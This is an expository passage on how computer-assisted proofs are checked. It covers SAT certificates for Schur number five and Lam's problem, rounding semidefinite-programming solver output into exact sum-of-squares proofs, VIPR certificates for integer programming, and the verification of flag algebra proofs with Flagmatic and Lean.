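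With five colours, Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that one can get as far as 160 and no further. People had known since 1994 that 160 was possible, and as with the triples, that half is easy to check. Ruling out 161 took over 14 CPU years, though the computation ran on so many processors at once that it finished in less than three days. Reports of the proof's size can differ because the log exists in more than one format. Heule gives 0.88 petabytes for the compressed DRAT version and 2.18 petabytes for the compressed LRAT version. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.)

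Here the work included a formally verified checker from the start. Adding the hints took 20.5 CPU years, and the ACL2 checker then took another 15.6, so checking the proof required more than twice as much computing as finding it. The verified part includes the argument that lets the solver ignore the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Heule left the encoding unverified because a dozen lines of straightforward C can generate it. That seems reasonable for such a simple formula.

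### Lam's problem

Checking a proof takes a lot of computation, but Lam's problem suggests that it does find errors. The problem is whether a projective plane of order ten exists, meaning an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line contains 11 points and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz completed a huge computer search in 1989 and found no such plane, and an independent search in 2011 also found none. Both searches used specially written programs and left no certificates. If a bug makes a search program skip a case, the output looks the same as if the program had ruled that case out.

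The proof that no projective plane of order ten exists treats three cases separately, based on the error-correcting code that such a plane would generate. In *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2019) used SAT solvers to produce a certificate for the first case, which other researchers had ruled out by computer in 1973. They found partial planes that earlier searches had missed because of unnoticed bugs. For the second case, *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) reports roughly a terabyte of DRAT logs, produced in about 30 hours on a desktop machine.

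The third case is by far the hardest. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) follows the steps of the 1989 search, which fills in a table of points and lines piece by piece. Like the earlier searches, the new one found 66 essentially different ways to fill in the first piece. But the 1989, 2011 and 2020 searches all gave different counts for the second piece, so at least one of the older searches must have miscounted. The 2020 search came with certificates that it had missed nothing at this step.

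Every search still found that no plane exists. A wrong count can be harmless if a program has only listed the same pattern twice. The missed partial planes are more worrying, because a search that overlooks partial planes could also overlook a complete one. The 2011 search was an independent check, but two programs reaching the same conclusion did not show that either had covered every case. The certified version relies on results from the 1970s that had no computer-checked proofs, so the link between its formulas and the theorem is less secure than it is for the Pythagorean triples.

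### A result from 2026

Newer work aims to verify both the search and its link to the theorem. In 1999 Paul Erdős and András Gyárfás made a conjecture about colouring the lines between points, as in the six-point example above. For five colours and 26 points, it states that no colouring puts all five colours on the lines among every six points. Xia and Szeider (2026) proved this case in *Erdős–Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings*. Such a colouring does exist for 25 points.

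Writing the whole question as one formula was impractical. Even for the next smaller case, with four colours and 17 points, a leading SAT solver reached no answer within an hour. Xia and Szeider therefore considered only the colour with the fewest lines. It has at most 65 of the 325 lines, and a standard inequality shows that it has at least 55. Any six points have 15 lines among them, and each of the five colours must appear at least once, so between 1 and 11 of those lines have the chosen colour. The solver then only had to show that no pattern of lines in a single colour meets these conditions.

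This shortcut makes the search possible, but the formulas no longer state the conjecture directly. The researchers proved the connection between the formulas and the conjecture in Lean, with AI tools helping to write the formal proof. The Lean theorem assumes that no suitable single-colour pattern exists, and the SAT computation establishes that assumption outside Lean. To check the encoding, they wrote a second program that rebuilt the basic formulas from their definitions and compared the two versions. The comparison detected all three errors they planted to test it.

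The computation has 12,296 subproblems, and their DRAT logs total 5.5 terabytes. The solver also added about 273 million clauses to avoid examining the same pattern again with its points relabelled. Each of these clauses comes with the relabelling that justifies it, and a separate program checked them all. The main search took 2,540 core-hours, and certifying it took 8,905. Checking the logs with drat-trim took 22% of the certification time, and repeating the search and producing the logs took most of the rest. Xia and Szeider did not keep all the logs, so anyone who wants to check the full set must regenerate it from the recorded inputs.

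Neither drat-trim nor the program that checked the relabellings has been formally proved correct. In that respect the result has weaker support than the one for Schur number five, although the link between its formula and its theorem is stronger. A newer framework can verify the encoding, the relabellings and the refutation together in Lean, but it handles only a single formula and does not yet support splitting a problem into thousands of parts.

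## What does checking a bound from semidefinite programming involve?

Each step in a SAT log is either right or wrong, but a semidefinite programming solver calculates with decimals and stops once its errors look small enough. Many bounds in geometry, physics and engineering come from such solvers. The certificate is a matrix of numbers, and an error in the sixth decimal place can invalidate the proof.

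### Bounding a polynomial with squares

To prove that f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 2 never falls below some number λ, it is enough to write f(x) − λ as a sum of squares, because the square of a real number is never negative. Semidefinite programming turns the search for suitable squares into a search for a matrix.

A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. (vᵀQv is the sum, over all i and j, of the entry of Q in row i and column j times the ith and jth entries of v.) Equivalently, Q has no negative eigenvalues. A two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d) is positive semidefinite exactly when a and d are at least 0 and ad ≥ b².

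For this polynomial, take v = (1, x, x²). The symmetric matrices with vᵀQv = f(x) − λ all have the following rows, for some number c:

(2 − λ, 0, −c), (0, 2c − 2, 0), (−c, 0, 1)

The number c is free because x² can come from x times x or from 1 times x², and changing c only changes how the coefficient of x² is split between the two. If Q is positive semidefinite, its eigenvectors give the squares. The middle entry has to be at least 0, so c must be at least 1. The four corner entries form a two-by-two matrix, which is positive semidefinite only if 2 − λ ≥ c². Together these give λ ≤ 2 − c² ≤ 1, and λ = 1 is possible only when c = 1. The proof is then f(x) − 1 = (x² − 1)². Since f(1) = 1, no higher bound is possible.

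### Weak duality

In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil write a semidefinite program as the problem of minimising ⟨C, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices X that satisfy the equations ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ. The matrices C and Aᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are given, and ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of C and X.

Every such problem has a dual, in which the unknowns are numbers yᵢ, one for each equation. The aim is to maximise the sum of the bᵢyᵢ, on the condition that the matrix D = C − ΣyᵢAᵢ is positive semidefinite. Weak duality states that any yᵢ meeting this condition give a lower bound on the original problem. The proof starts by using the equations to replace each bᵢ:

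⟨C, X⟩ − Σbᵢyᵢ = ⟨C, X⟩ − Σyᵢ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = ⟨D, X⟩

Because X is positive semidefinite, it is a sum of matrices of the form uuᵀ, where each u is a unit eigenvector scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For each u, ⟨D, uuᵀ⟩ = uᵀDu, which is at least 0 because D is positive semidefinite. So ⟨D, X⟩ ≥ 0, and ⟨C, X⟩ is at least Σbᵢyᵢ.

The proof doesn't require the yᵢ to be the best possible or depend on how they were found. The yᵢ are therefore a certificate, just as the names of the five colleagues were a certificate that a sixth working pair was impossible. The checker confirms that D is positive semidefinite and calculates the bound.

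In the polynomial example, X is the matrix vvᵀ, whose entries are powers of x. One equation sets its top-left entry to 1, and another sets the entry for x times x equal to the entry for 1 times x². The numbers yᵢ for these two equations are λ and c, and D is the matrix Q.

### Why decimal output is not a proof

Suppose a solver returns λ = 1 and c = 0.999999. The middle entry of Q is then −0.000002, and the sum of squares becomes

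f(x) − 1 = (x² − 0.999999)² − 0.000002x² + 0.000001999999

This equation is correct, but one of its terms is negative, so it doesn't show that the right-hand side is always at least 0. Lowering λ doesn't help, because the middle entry depends only on c. A value of c slightly above 1, such as 1.000001, also fails with λ = 1, because c² is then greater than 2 − λ.

But c = 1.001 works with λ = 0.997:

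f(x) − 0.997 = (x² − 1.001)² + 0.002x² + 0.000999

Anyone can confirm this equation by multiplying out the bracket. Every term on the right is at least 0, so the equation gives an exact proof of a slightly weaker bound.

The trouble at λ = 1 is typical. If all the eigenvalues of Q were positive, they would stay positive after a small enough increase in λ, so λ could not have been the best bound. At the best bound, Q therefore always has a zero eigenvalue, which the slightest error can make negative. Because of decimal errors, the equations also hold only approximately. Wajid and Sankaranarayanan list four ways in which a "successful" sum-of-squares solution can fail to become a proof in *SOS Certificate Repair via DSOS and Rational LP*. The most common is that the two sides of the equation no longer match after rounding.

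The solver's output is still good evidence that the minimum of f is about 1. On harder problems, though, the output can be badly wrong.

### Wrong answers from standard solvers

When a problem has constraints, researchers look for a sum-of-squares proof up to a chosen degree. Each degree gives a semidefinite program, whose exact optimum is the best bound a proof of that degree can establish. Higher degrees sometimes improve the bound.

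Consider the smallest x that satisfies x ≥ 0 and x² ≥ 1. The answer is obviously 1. A proof that x ≥ λ would have to take the form

x − λ = s₀ + s₁x + s₂(x² − 1)

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares. The highest powers of x in s₀ and s₂(x² − 1) are even and have positive coefficients, so they cannot cancel each other, and s₁x cannot cancel them because its highest power is odd. Since the left-hand side has no power above x, s₂ must be 0 and the other two must be constants. That leaves λ = −s₀, which is at most 0. Proofs of this form can establish only that x ≥ 0, however high the degree.

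In *Strange Behaviors of Interior-point Methods for Solving Semidefinite Programming Problems*, Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu (2012) found that the values standard solvers reported for the semidefinite programs of a one-variable problem converged to the problem's true minimum, although the programs' correct values were well below it. Waki (2013) published the test files. Four standard solvers (SeDuMi, SDPA, CSDP and SDPT3) return 1 where the correct value is 0, while SDPA-GMP, which calculates with more digits, returns 0. In a second set of problems, standard solvers return −1.5 although no matrix satisfies the conditions. According to Muramatsu, Waki and Tunçel (2013), in *A Perturbed Sums of Squares Theorem for Polynomial Optimization and its Applications*, a solver can return a wrong optimum without reporting any numerical error.

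A user who only wanted the minimum of the original problem would have been right to believe the value 1, but no certificate supports it. Lasserre and Magron (2018) explain how this happens in *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization*. A solver accepts equations that hold to within a small tolerance, so in effect it can alter the polynomial's coefficients slightly. Their example, x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1/27, has a minimum of 0. Subtracting a constant from this polynomial never leaves a sum of squares, so the semidefinite program has no solution. A solver nevertheless returned a bound of about −0.0001 and located all four minimum points to four digits. Adding a tiny multiple of 1 + x¹⁶ + y¹⁶ to the polynomial does produce a sum of squares, and the solver had effectively solved a problem altered in this way.

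The errors do not always help. Lasserre and Magron also describe a polynomial whose lowest point is at x = 100, with a slightly higher local minimum at x = 1. The solver returned only the point near x = 1.

In October 2026 Kočvara, in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, tested solvers on a family of problems with known exact answers. The answer at level n is −1/(n(n − 2)), so at level 11 it is −1/99, or about −0.0101. Five of the seven solvers gave these results:

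| Solver | Reported value | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| DSDP | −0.0101 | optimal |
| Hypatia | −0.0128 | optimal |
| COSMO | −0.0469 | optimal |
| SCS | −0.0609 | optimal |
| Clarabel | −0.0191 | almost optimal |

Of the four solvers that reported an optimal solution, only DSDP had the right value. Clarabel's values for the problem and its dual agreed to every printed digit, but both were almost twice the correct value. Users often find such agreement reassuring, but weak duality guarantees that the correct value lies between the two only when both solutions meet their conditions exactly, not approximately.

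Plotting the results from many levels doesn't reliably expose the problem either. From level 9 to level 45, one series from the solver CSDP follows a smooth curve that shrinks roughly like 1/n, whereas the correct values shrink like 1/n². All these wrong values were too low, so they were weak but true lower bounds on the minimum of the original problem, which is 0. Waki's examples are worse for anyone who wants a certificate, because the solvers returned stronger bounds than any proof of the required form could establish.

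### Turning decimals into a proof

Rounding can be enough to guess the exact answer when that answer is a simple number. For example, rounding c = 0.999999 to the nearest thousandth gives exactly 1, and the proof is valid with that value.

Peyrl and Parrilo published a more general method in 2008, which *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) sets out step by step. The method first rounds every entry of the solver's matrix to a fraction. Rounding usually breaks the equations the matrix must satisfy, so the next step, called projection, replaces the rounded matrix with the nearest one that satisfies them exactly. Finally, an exact calculation with fractions either writes the result as a sum of squares or shows that the matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

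Suppose the target is λ = 0.997, and after rounding the matrix has 0.0017 in the middle and −1.001 in the two corners that should contain −c. These three entries add up to the coefficient of x², which should be −2 but comes to −2.0003. Projection corrects this by adding 0.0001 to each entry, giving 0.0018 in the middle and −1.0009 in the corners. This is the matrix for c = 1.0009, and it proves the bound exactly because 2 − λ = 1.003 is greater than 1.0009².

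*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) gives a condition that guarantees the method works. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, and δ the distance from that matrix to the nearest one that satisfies the equations. If m is greater than δ and rounding moves the matrix by less than √(m² − δ²), the projected matrix is positive semidefinite. This is because, by Pythagoras's theorem, the projected matrix is less than m away from the solver's matrix, so none of its eigenvalues can be negative.

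Rounding is safe only if the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is far enough above 0 that the rounding error can't make it negative. At the best bound that eigenvalue is 0, so no rounding is safe. Asking for a slightly weaker bound, such as 0.997 instead of 1, allows the eigenvalue to be positive.

Jansson and colleagues keep the solver's numbers and calculate how much their errors could lower the bound. With λ = 1 and c = 0.999999, the smallest eigenvalue of Q is −0.000002, so Q does not prove a bound of 1. Their formula lowers the bound by the product of three numbers: the number of rows in the matrix, the size of the negative eigenvalue, and an upper limit on the eigenvalues of X. For x between −2 and 2, the largest eigenvalue of vvᵀ is 1 + x² + x⁴, which is at most 21. The correction is therefore 3 × 0.000002 × 21 = 0.000126, and f(x) is at least 0.999874 in that range. Outside it, f(x) is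 greater than 10, so the bound of 0.999874 holds for every x.

With larger matrices, the computer also makes rounding errors when it calculates the eigenvalues. Jansson and colleagues handle these errors with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and keeps the true value between them. These calculations take little time compared with solving the problem if an upper limit on the eigenvalues of X is known. Otherwise, the program has to solve slightly altered problems, which push the solution away from the edge, until one gives a valid bound or the attempt fails. Such difficulties are common. Jansson and colleagues cite a study in which 32 of 85 problems from a standard test library were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data could leave the problem or its dual with no solution.

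In *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (December 2025), Naceur, Wang and colleagues combined rounding and projection with a correction to the bound. One of their problems is to find how strongly quantum theory allows measurements on separated particles to be correlated. Researchers need an upper limit on this correlation, and if the limit is even slightly too low, they may wrongly conclude, for example, that two particles in an experiment are entangled.

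Their method first rounds and projects the solver's matrix. If the smallest eigenvalue is then −ε, they add ε to every diagonal entry, which makes the matrix positive semidefinite, and raise the upper bound by ε times the number of rows. The correction is valid when the problem restricts the size of its variables, as it does for many quantum measurements. It weakens the bound more as matrices grow. More precise solvers can reduce ε, but in large problems the size of the correction depends mostly on the number of rows. A negative eigenvalue after projection shows only that this matrix does not prove the solver's original bound, which may still be true.

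### When rounding cannot work

Some users need the exact value. If λ has to be 1 in the polynomial example, then c has to be exactly 1. The points where f reaches its minimum can be used to find Q without rounding c. Since f(1) = f(−1) = 1, vᵀQv is 0 for both v = (1, 1, 1) and v = (1, −1, 1). A positive semidefinite matrix must send any such vector to zero. The only symmetric matrices that do this to both vectors are multiples of the one with rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The bottom-right entry of Q is 1, so Q must be this matrix.

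In *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) developed a method for cases like this. It uses the solver's approximate output to identify vectors that the exact matrix sends to zero, then searches for a solution in fractions to the smaller problem that remains. They turned some of the results into proofs that Coq could check. Reducing a problem can also help the solver. *Partial facial reduction* reports that Waki's problems have no solution with room to spare on one side, and that SeDuMi gives correct results once they are reduced.

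Monniaux and Corbineau assume that at least one solution consists entirely of fractions, but some problems have none. For example, suppose two matrices must both be positive semidefinite, one with rows (1, t) and (t, 2), the other with rows (2t, 2) and (2, t). The first requires t² ≤ 2, and the second requires t ≥ 0 and t² ≥ 2. The only solution is t = √2, which is irrational, so any fraction, however close, violates one of the conditions.

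An exact certificate can include an irrational number such as √2 by describing it as the solution of t² = 2 between 1.4 and 1.5. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2025), in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, show how to use an approximate solution to construct a system of polynomial equations that singles out an exact one. Their guarantee applies when the exact solution has the highest possible rank, meaning as few zero eigenvalues as possible. The method certified many problems on which an earlier, purely exact method had failed. However, it needs a more complicated checker, which has to solve polynomial equations exactly instead of only adding and multiplying fractions.

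### Kissing numbers

One of the best-known uses of these methods is to bound kissing numbers. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space. The hard part is to prove that no arrangement fits more.

Let u₁, ..., u_N be the unit vectors pointing from the central ball to the N balls that touch it. The balls don't overlap, so the angle between any two of these vectors is at least 60 degrees, which means uᵢ·uⱼ is at most 1/2 when i and j differ. An older method uses a polynomial F that is never positive between −1 and 1/2. If F₀ is the average of F over the sphere, the matrix with entries F(uᵢ·uⱼ) − F₀ must also be positive semidefinite for every choice of directions.

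By the second property, the sum of F(uᵢ·uⱼ) over all pairs, including each ball paired with itself, is at least N²F₀. By the first, the sum is at most N × F(1), because only the N terms that pair a ball with itself can be positive. Therefore N is at most F(1)/F₀.

In eight dimensions, F(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)²t²(t − 1/2) works, and every number in the certificate is rational. Since F(1) = 9/4 and F₀ = 3/320, N is at most F(1)/F₀ = 240. An arrangement of 240 balls exists, so the maximum is exactly 240.

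Most dimensions have no such convenient polynomial. In 2008 Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin strengthened the method by considering triples of balls as well as pairs, which leads to a semidefinite program. Hans Mittelmann and Vallentin then calculated the bounds to high accuracy and obtained about 44.999 in five dimensions. Because a kissing number is a whole number, this bound excludes 45. It does so by only about a thousandth, so the size of the solver's errors matters.

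Such a bound is also easier to prove because the number of balls is a whole number, so any exact bound below 45 is good enough. Researchers can accept a slightly weaker solution whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues. They then use interval arithmetic to confirm that the eigenvalues are positive and that there is enough room to correct the remaining errors in the equations. Fabrício Machado and Fernando de Oliveira Filho used this kind of check when they improved the bounds for dimensions 9 to 23 in 2018. In four dimensions, David de Laat, Nando Leijenhorst and Willem de Muinck Keizer wanted to prove that the best arrangement of 24 balls is unique. They needed an exact solution, because a bound of 24.1 would exclude a 25th ball but would not settle uniqueness. Researchers face the same choice between an exact solution and a slightly weaker one in flag algebra proofs, which concern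 patterns in large graphs.

### Integer programming

Integer programming, which companies use to plan deliveries and schedules, has a similar weakness. The task is to minimise a cost when some quantities must be whole numbers. The leading solvers calculate with decimals and contain millions of lines of code. Szeider (2026) notes in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* that researchers have documented wrong results even from mature solvers.

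VIPR is a certificate format for these problems. A certificate contains a solution, which shows that the claimed value can be achieved, and a list of derived inequalities, which shows that no solution has a lower value. Each step in the derivation uses one of four rules. It may add multiples of earlier inequalities, round a bound when the quantity must be a whole number, introduce an assumption, or combine two cases that cover every possibility.

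In Szeider's example, x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, and 3x₁ + 2x₂ must be at least 4. The cost is 2x₁ + 3x₂. Setting both to 1 costs 5, and this argument shows that nothing is cheaper:

1. Suppose x₂ = 0. Then 3x₁ must be at least 4, which is impossible because x₁ is at most 1.
2. Suppose x₂ is at least 1. Adding 2/3 of the condition 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 to 5/3 of the assumption x₂ ≥ 1 gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 13/3. The cost is a whole number, so it is at least 5.
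3. These cases cover every possibility, so the cost is always at least 5.

The multipliers 2/3 and 5/3 play the same role as the numbers yᵢ in weak duality. A solver reports them as decimals, such as 0.6667, and Szeider's program, Vorc, converts them into fractions. It starts with denominators of up to a million and allows larger ones if the exact check fails. If the resulting inequality doesn't quite match the cost, Vorc adds a multiple of a known limit on one of the variables, which may weaken the bound slightly but keeps it valid. The difficulty with √2 cannot arise here, because a linear problem whose data are fractions has an optimal solution made of fractions if it has one.

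Vorc can use a closed-source commercial solver such as Gurobi. The main alternative to Vorc is an exact mode of the solver SCIP, which records the steps of its proof as it searches. On 69 generated problems, Vorc's certificates were on average 14.4 times smaller than SCIP's. On a standard collection of 223 harder problems, Vorc solved 14 that SCIP could not solve within an hour, but failed on 26 that SCIP solved.

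A VIPR checker such as viprchk repeats every step with exact fractions, so the solver's rounding errors cannot affect the result. Users still have to trust the checker and the definition of the format. Szeider cites work by Wood and colleagues, who translated the VIPR rules into logical formulas so that another program could check certificates. They found ambiguities in the format's specification.

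## What does checking a flag algebra proof involve?

A flag algebra proof gives a limit on how often a small pattern can occur in a large graph, a network of points with lines between some pairs of them. Much of the certificate consists of matrices, which a computer finds by semidefinite programming and rounds to fractions. The proof also depends on a list of small graphs, so a checker has to confirm that the list is complete as well as check the matrices. If a graph is missing, a false limit can appear to be proved.

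Alexander Razborov published the flag algebra method in 2007. To prove that some density is at most c, a mathematician adds averages of squares to it. These averages can't be negative, so if the total is at most c, the density is too. The hard part is choosing squares that make the total easy to bound.

### Mantel's theorem

Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan (2011) use Mantel's theorem to explain the flag algebra method in *On applications of Razborov's flag algebra calculus to extremal 3-graph theory*. The theorem concerns graphs without triangles, where no three vertices are all joined to each other. In the limit as such graphs grow, at most half of all pairs of vertices can be joined by an edge. Small graphs can exceed this limit, such as a square, which has no triangle but has edges between four of its six pairs of vertices.

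Choose three vertices at random from a large triangle-free graph. They have zero, one or two edges between them. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chances of these outcomes, which add up to 1. Three vertices form three pairs, so the edge density d of the whole graph is

d = 0 × p₀ + 1/3 × p₁ + 2/3 × p₂

This shows only that d is at most 2/3. For d to reach 2/3, almost every set of three vertices would need two edges, which is impossible. The square accounts for the reason: if a vertex is joined to many others, no two of those can be joined to each other, so any three of them have zero edges.

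Label one vertex v. Every other vertex is either "not joined" or "joined" to v. These two small pictures, each with one labelled vertex, are the flags. Let x be the fraction of other vertices not joined to v, and y the fraction joined to it. The matrix with rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2) gives

x²/2 − xy/2 − yx/2 + y²/2 = (x − y)²/2

which is never negative, so its average over all choices of v isn't either.

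The next step is to write that average in terms of p₀, p₁ and p₂. Pick two other vertices at random. The chance that neither is joined to v is x², and the chance that only the second is joined is xy. These values are slightly off because the two picks must be different vertices, but the error vanishes as the graph grows. Choosing v and two others amounts to choosing three vertices and labelling one of them at random, so each three-vertex graph can be treated separately:

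| Edges | Neither joined | Only second joined | Only first joined | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the graph has one edge, for example, v is the isolated vertex with probability 1/3, and neither of the other two vertices is joined to it. Otherwise v is an end of the edge, and exactly one of the other two is joined to it.

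Multiplying the four columns by the matrix entries 1/2, −1/2, −1/2 and 1/2 and adding them up gives the matrix term for each graph:

| Edges | Edge density | Matrix term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

In the limit, d is therefore at most p₀/2 + p₁/6 + p₂/2. Since the three chances add up to 1, this is at most 1/2.

The bound of 1/2 cannot be lowered. A graph whose vertices are split into two equal groups, with every edge between the groups and none within them, has no triangles, and its density approaches 1/2 as the number of vertices grows. The total for one edge is only 1/6, so p₁ must approach 0 in triangle-free graphs whose density approaches 1/2. In those graphs, p₂ therefore approaches 3/4 and p₀ approaches 1/4.

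### What the checker must confirm

In a real case, the checker has to confirm four things:

1. The list of small graphs is complete.
2. Every density in the tables is right.
3. Each matrix is exactly positive semidefinite.
4. The total for every small graph is within the claimed bound.

Without these checks, a false bound could appear to be proved, as Mantel's theorem illustrates. If the graph with two edges were missing from the list, a matrix of zeros would seem to prove that d is at most 1/3. An unnecessary graph can't make the bound false, since it can only raise the largest total. With the full list, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0) gives totals of 0, −1/3 and 0, which would mean that almost no pairs have an edge. That matrix isn't positive semidefinite, because it adds −2xy, which is negative whenever x and y are both positive.

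The Erdős pentagon theorem is a small example from research. It states that in a large triangle-free graph, at most 24/625 (3.84%) of all sets of five vertices form a five-sided ring. It is easy to reach this value by arranging five equal groups of vertices in a ring and drawing every edge between neighbouring groups. Five random vertices fall into five different groups with probability 5!/5⁵ = 24/625, and then they form a ring.

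The proof that no graph does better uses the 14 triangle-free graphs on five vertices and three matrices. Each matrix corresponds to one way of drawing edges among three labelled vertices. If there are no edges among them, a fourth vertex can be joined to any subset of them, which gives 2³ = 8 flags and a matrix with eight rows. If there is one edge, the fourth vertex can't be joined to both its ends, which leaves six flags. With two edges, five flags remain. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) needed 2,832 density identities to check this proof, compared with 15 for Mantel's theorem.

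Their certificate came from Flagmatic, a program by Emil Vaughan that automates these proofs. A Flagmatic file contains a description of the problem, the bound, the small graphs, the arrangements of labelled vertices, the flags and the matrices. It represents graphs as strings. For example, "4:121324" is the graph with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. The file is text, but it isn't always practical to read. *Minimum Number of k-Cliques in Graphs with Bounded Independence Number* (2012) warns that some of its certificates contain integers with hundreds of digits.

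The lists also grow quickly. Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan study 3-graphs, in which each edge joins three vertices instead of two. There are 34 different 3-graphs on five vertices, 2,136 on six and 7,013,320 on seven.

### Flagmatic and FlagAlgebraToolbox

The user gives Flagmatic the forbidden patterns and the size of the small graphs. The program lists the graphs and flags, calculates the densities, runs a semidefinite programming solver and converts the output to fractions. If the bound doesn't have to be the best possible, Flagmatic writes each matrix as LLᵀ and rounds the entries of L to fractions. LLᵀ is positive semidefinite whatever fractions L contains, and the rounding usually worsens the bound by less than a millionth.

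To get the best bound exactly, Flagmatic uses a graph that achieves it. In the graphs that achieve the bound in Mantel's theorem, each vertex is joined to half of the others, so x = y = 1/2, and the square must be zero there. As with the polynomial x⁴ − 2x² + 2, this determines the matrix up to a multiple, so only one number is left to round. Flagmatic stores two matrices, R and Q′, and the matrix in the proof is RQ′Rᵀ. Here R is the column (1, −1) and Q′ is the number 1/2.

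*FlagAlgebraToolbox* (Bodnár, 2026) describes a newer program that handles many kinds of structure, including graphs with directions or colours. A six-line script proves the bound in Mantel's theorem. Another example bounds how often four vertices can form a path. The solver gives about 0.213572. Rounding with denominators up to 512 gives a bound of 111/512, or about 0.2168, while denominators up to 1,048,576 give about 0.213574. Both bounds are valid, but the second is much closer to the solver's value.

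### How independent are the checkers?

FlagAlgebraToolbox can save a certificate and check it later, but the checking command is part of the same package. A bug in how the package lists graphs could therefore affect both the search and the check. The user also has to set up the same forbidden patterns again before running the check.

Flagmatic comes with a separate script, inspect_certificate.py. Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan call it independent of Flagmatic, and *On the inducibility of oriented graphs on four vertices* (2020) also refers readers to this "independent checker program". The script recalculates the densities of pairs of flags with its own code, so it can expose errors in Flagmatic's calculations. It also stops with an error if a flag it needs is missing. But Vaughan wrote both programs, and the script takes important information from the certificate without checking it.

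A later version of Vaughan's *inspect_certificate.py* (2011), with additions by other researchers, reads the list of small graphs and the densities of the target pattern from the file. It calculates RQ′Rᵀ but doesn't test whether the result is positive semidefinite. It then prints the calculated bound, which the user has to compare with the claimed one. For Mantel's theorem with the bad matrix above, it would print a bound of 0.

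A careful user can catch the bad matrix by having the script display Q′. In the format that Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan describe, Q′ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and they must all be positive, so the bad matrix would show up as an entry of −1/2. Checking the list of graphs is harder, because the user has to generate it again with another program.

An incomplete list can even produce the answer mathematicians expect. Pál Turán conjectured that the edge density of a 3-graph is at most 5/9 in the limit if no four vertices have all four possible edges. Razborov proved this bound under the extra condition that no four vertices have exactly one edge. A certificate for his theorem lists only 3-graphs that meet both conditions. If someone deleted the extra condition from the file's description, the script would still print 5/9, and the file would look like a proof of Turán's full conjecture.

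A separate checker can also have bugs. One option in the script tests for stability, which roughly means that every nearly optimal graph resembles the optimal one. According to a comment in the code, a certain graph must have at least two fewer vertices than the graphs on the list, but the code only tests that it has no more vertices than they do. If the graph were one vertex too large, the script would print "OK" next to a false statement. This bug doesn't affect the bounds or show that any published result is wrong.

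Some papers describe more thorough checks. The procedure in *Minimum number of edges that occur in odd cycles* (2016) has eight steps, which start with regenerating all the graphs and flags and include a test that the matrices are positive definite. *A Sharp Spectral Mantel Theorem for Quantum Transport* (2026) comes with a program that itself lists all 5,789 triangle-free graphs on six numbered vertices and finds that 38 are different when the numbers are ignored. The program then reconstructs the density tables, tests three matrices with 2, 13 and 9 rows using exact fractions, and checks the equation for each of the 38 graphs. The margin is zero for seven graphs and at least 107/5400 for the other 31.

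This program doesn't rely on the solver or on a list of graphs in the certificate, but it is part of the paper's own supplementary material. A check by other people gives better protection against a mistake that the authors made twice. For example, Rahil Baber and John Talbot independently verified Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan's results.

### What referees and readers take on trust

Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan prove the upper bound in several of their theorems with a single sentence, in which they say that the bound comes from a Flagmatic calculation and where to find the certificate. They explain that writing the calculations out would take thousands of pages without being very informative. A referee can check the other half of each theorem, the example that achieves the bound, by reading an ordinary argument, but has to run a program to check the upper bound.

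*Strong Forms of Stability from Flag Algebra Calculations* (2017) says readers can generate the certificates again with Flagmatic, run the inspection script, or write their own verifier. These provide quite different evidence. Running Flagmatic again would reveal a damaged file, but it would probably repeat any bug in the program. The 2012 paper on cliques says the script performs "some level of verification" and expresses the hope that others will verify the certificates independently. Journals don't usually publish referees' reports, so later readers often can't tell whether a referee did any of this.

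Readers who don't run any code rely on the authors' programs and their word that the file matches the theorem. Those who run Vaughan's script still have to trust the list of graphs and the target densities, and inspect Q′ themselves. They also rely on Razborov's general theory, but that is a published mathematical argument they can read.

Comparing a bound with known examples gives some protection against error. An upper bound of 1/3 in Mantel's theorem must be wrong, because a known graph reaches 1/2. But this check only catches bounds that are lower than a known example. It would not expose the altered certificate for Turán's conjecture, because its bound of 5/9 is exactly the density of Turán's construction.

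### Formal verification

Jeong and colleagues have formally verified seven flag algebra bounds in Lean, including those in Mantel's theorem and the pentagon theorem. For these two theorems, they also proved in Lean that suitable graphs achieve the bound. As far as they know, theirs is the first formal proof of the pentagon theorem. They formalised Razborov's theory as well, so readers don't have to trust the step from small graphs to large ones.

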